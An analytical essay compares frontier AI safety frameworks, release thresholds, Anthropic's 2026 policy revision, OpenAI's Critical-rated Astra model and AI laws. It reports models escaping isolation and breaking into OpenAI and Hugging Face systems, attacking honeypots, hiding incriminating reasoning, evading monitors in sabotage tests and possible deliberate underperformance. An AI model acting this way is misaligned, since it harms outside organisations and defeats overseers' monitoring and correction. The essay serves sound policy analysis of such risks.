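OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is only half of a risk threshold, because it sets a severity without a probability. A model has High capability if it would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it would open up a new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. According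 to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises the company's leaders, who decide what counts as sufficient.

In its framework, OpenAI measures biological capability against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But Fortune (2025) reported that the same framework allows the company to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

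Google DeepMind's critical capability levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company sets lower alert thresholds so that it can respond before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

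Meta's 2025 framework started from a list of catastrophes. If a model could make one of them possible, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would only give significant help in causing one, Meta would keep it in-house until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

Similar-sounding thresholds can differ widely. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires the rate of AI progress to double. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A company that doubled its pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

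None of the five policies sets a confidence level for release. OpenAI's policy comes closest to using a bound, but only when a model may be underperforming on purpose. One possible response in that case is to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. According to the change log in its current policy, the company replaced this buffer with more general requirements in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That uncertainty seems a better reason to choose a cautious number than to have none.

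### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that quoted xAI's criteria, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A company that adopted the best practices already in the other frameworks could have scored 52% overall, so much of the shortfall didn't depend on unsolved research problems.

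The study scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could score well by writing down a risk tolerance and then ignoring it, while a careful company that documented little would score poorly. The criteria also resemble the method of Campos and colleagues, so a developer would lose marks for relying mainly on capability thresholds, the approach Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024.

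The low marks on risk tolerance are still a serious problem for anyone who wants a measured limit, because setting one requires a stated tolerance. The study predates Anthropic's largest policy revision, which moved further away from fixed limits.

### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed levels

Under Anthropic's earlier policies, if a model reached a certain capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further. If it couldn't build them in time, it would pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for distant levels.

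For each threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as classifiers and access controls, to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers in general make a strong argument that their models would not make even well-funded groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security that can stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide safeguards by itself.

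In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the fixed levels with some successes. They had led the company to build better classifiers against biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic found the levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

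Anthropic gave two other reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Second, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had outlined for more capable models. The research organisation RAND says its highest security standard, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined its future levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

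A recurring argument concerns competition. Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund mention another justification in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*: the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

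Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons. When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, a rule that uses the upper bound requires the developer to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic did much the same when it adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic says ambiguous results make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. But this is a problem of acting alone, and it would remain even if the tests were perfect.

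Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and possibly regulation. Anthropic won't get the same reaction if it admits to a high risk in a report and defends the release. Other companies might also weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for laws that would solve it. It could also have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability.

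However, the old promise had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover a rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also suggests that a release condition a company imposes on itself may last only until it becomes a burden.

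Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors, which is difficult. If Anthropic is unsure about them, it has no duty to wait, whereas under an upper-bound rule uncertainty counts against release. Since April, the policy has also said that the company may pause in other cases, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

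Anthropic has partly replaced the old levels with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report the company assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards working, says whether it thinks its models have crossed any thresholds, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and could object if the public summary were misleading.

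According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way. But the reports come out on a regular schedule, so Anthropic can release a model between them. It must provide a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The public may therefore get the full reasoning only after the model is in use.

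### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capability. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The framework itself didn't specify any, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out after the 2025 revision.

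OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company also held back its largest planned training run but continued smaller-scale work. Its reasons included a recent security incident and Astra's abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

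The evidence of Astra's capability was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

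The safeguards are harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell by about 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. The finished product also has classifiers and monitoring, which should lower that share further, but the announcement gives neither the resulting rate nor a limit to compare it with.

OpenAI also built honeypots that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hacking task. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The announcement doesn't include the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate. Both results are good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol under the test conditions, but they don't establish whether Astra is safe enough to release, which is what OpenAI had to decide.

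This episode shows that a voluntary framework can delay the release of a commercially important model. But OpenAI worked out what Critical safeguards should look like while the model that needed them was waiting for release, and then judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Fixing a limit in advance is meant to avoid this situation.

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes. Meanwhile, OpenAI still uses the old categories, as in its GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November.

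### Is release too late a checkpoint?

A model still inside the company can do serious damage before any release rule applies to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

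The monitoring that might have caught this wasn't running. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, a release test would not have helped, because the finished product could have passed it while the same model, with fewer safeguards, was dangerous in the lab.

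OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. For models at least as capable as Sol, the company also monitors all training and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

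In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

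A safety case could include a measured limit. For example, a developer might argue that a training run is safe partly because the upper bound on the rate of escape attempts is below 1 in 10,000. The rest of the case would explain why the test resembles the real training environment and what would stop an escape if one happened. Without such a limit, the people who approve the case, who may be the company's own leaders, also decide how much evidence is enough.

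In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can use the model during that time, so outsiders may learn of the risk weeks after it began. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

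Companies can measure a model's risk before using it internally, but the limits would have to be very strict. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This shows how the two models compare, but a threshold would require the rate itself. Even if a model caused no serious incidents in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate could be about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, if staff gave it a million such tasks a week, it would cause around 55 serious incidents a week.

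The flags may also miss some cases. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks when instructed to do so. A developer that set a limit for internal use would therefore also need to measure how often its monitors fail.

Release still needs its own check because it gives attackers access to the model and can't be undone if the weights are downloadable. A company could set separate conditions for continuing to train a model, letting staff use it and releasing it. Each condition would need its own tests, since an employee's coding agent has access that a customer's chatbot lacks, while the chatbot has to resist deliberate misuse.

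### What the laws require

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers, but a company that follows the AI Act's Code of Practice still judges for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. It reports the decision to the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use these powers to stop a release it considered too dangerous, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for doing so. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply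 with the Act, but may do so in other ways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards and explains how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

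The law also requires developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports broadly match what companies are expected to provide under California law and the EU Code.

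California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's framework, it sets a severity threshold but no maximum probability. OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm is much higher, starting at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Companies handle these differences with separate documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the EU. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A regulator therefore may not be able to enforce a promise made in a company's best-known safety policy.

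Large developers in California must follow the framework they publish under SB 53, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment probably matters more than the fine. The requirement gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promised to release only models with an upper bound on risk below 2% would break the law by releasing one at 2.1%, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

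New York's RAISE Act nearly included a release condition. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban set no numerical limit, so a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on a version that dropped the ban and largely followed California's approach. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

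### Proposals for government testing

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the US Congress in September to pass mandatory safety requirements based on capability, and said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress did so. In October, OpenAI proposed strengthening public institutions so that they could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It also wanted governments to help control the pace of frontier development.

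These proposals could make testing more independent, but a company required to let the government test its model could still release it after a worrying result. For a result to stop a release, a law would have to set a limit on measured risk or give someone the power to refuse. OpenAI lists stronger testing institutions among its priorities but doesn't name a result that would block a release.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says it thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to use similar standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering those standards. A reviewer with this authority could reject a weak argument, which no outsider can do under Anthropic's own policy. Applying the same standard to every developer would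 also answer Anthropic's complaint that a careful developer falls behind if it pauses alone.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would restrict what companies may build, not only what they may release. Because the limits would depend on capability, two systems with the same abilities but very different safeguards could face the same rule.

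A law based on capability thresholds would have the same ambiguity as Anthropic's fixed levels. If the law put the burden of proof on the government, developers could release models near a threshold until someone showed that the models were dangerous. If it put the burden on developers, they would have to keep those models under strict safeguards until they had better evidence. Congress could assign the burden of proof in the law itself, without waiting for the science of evaluation to improve.
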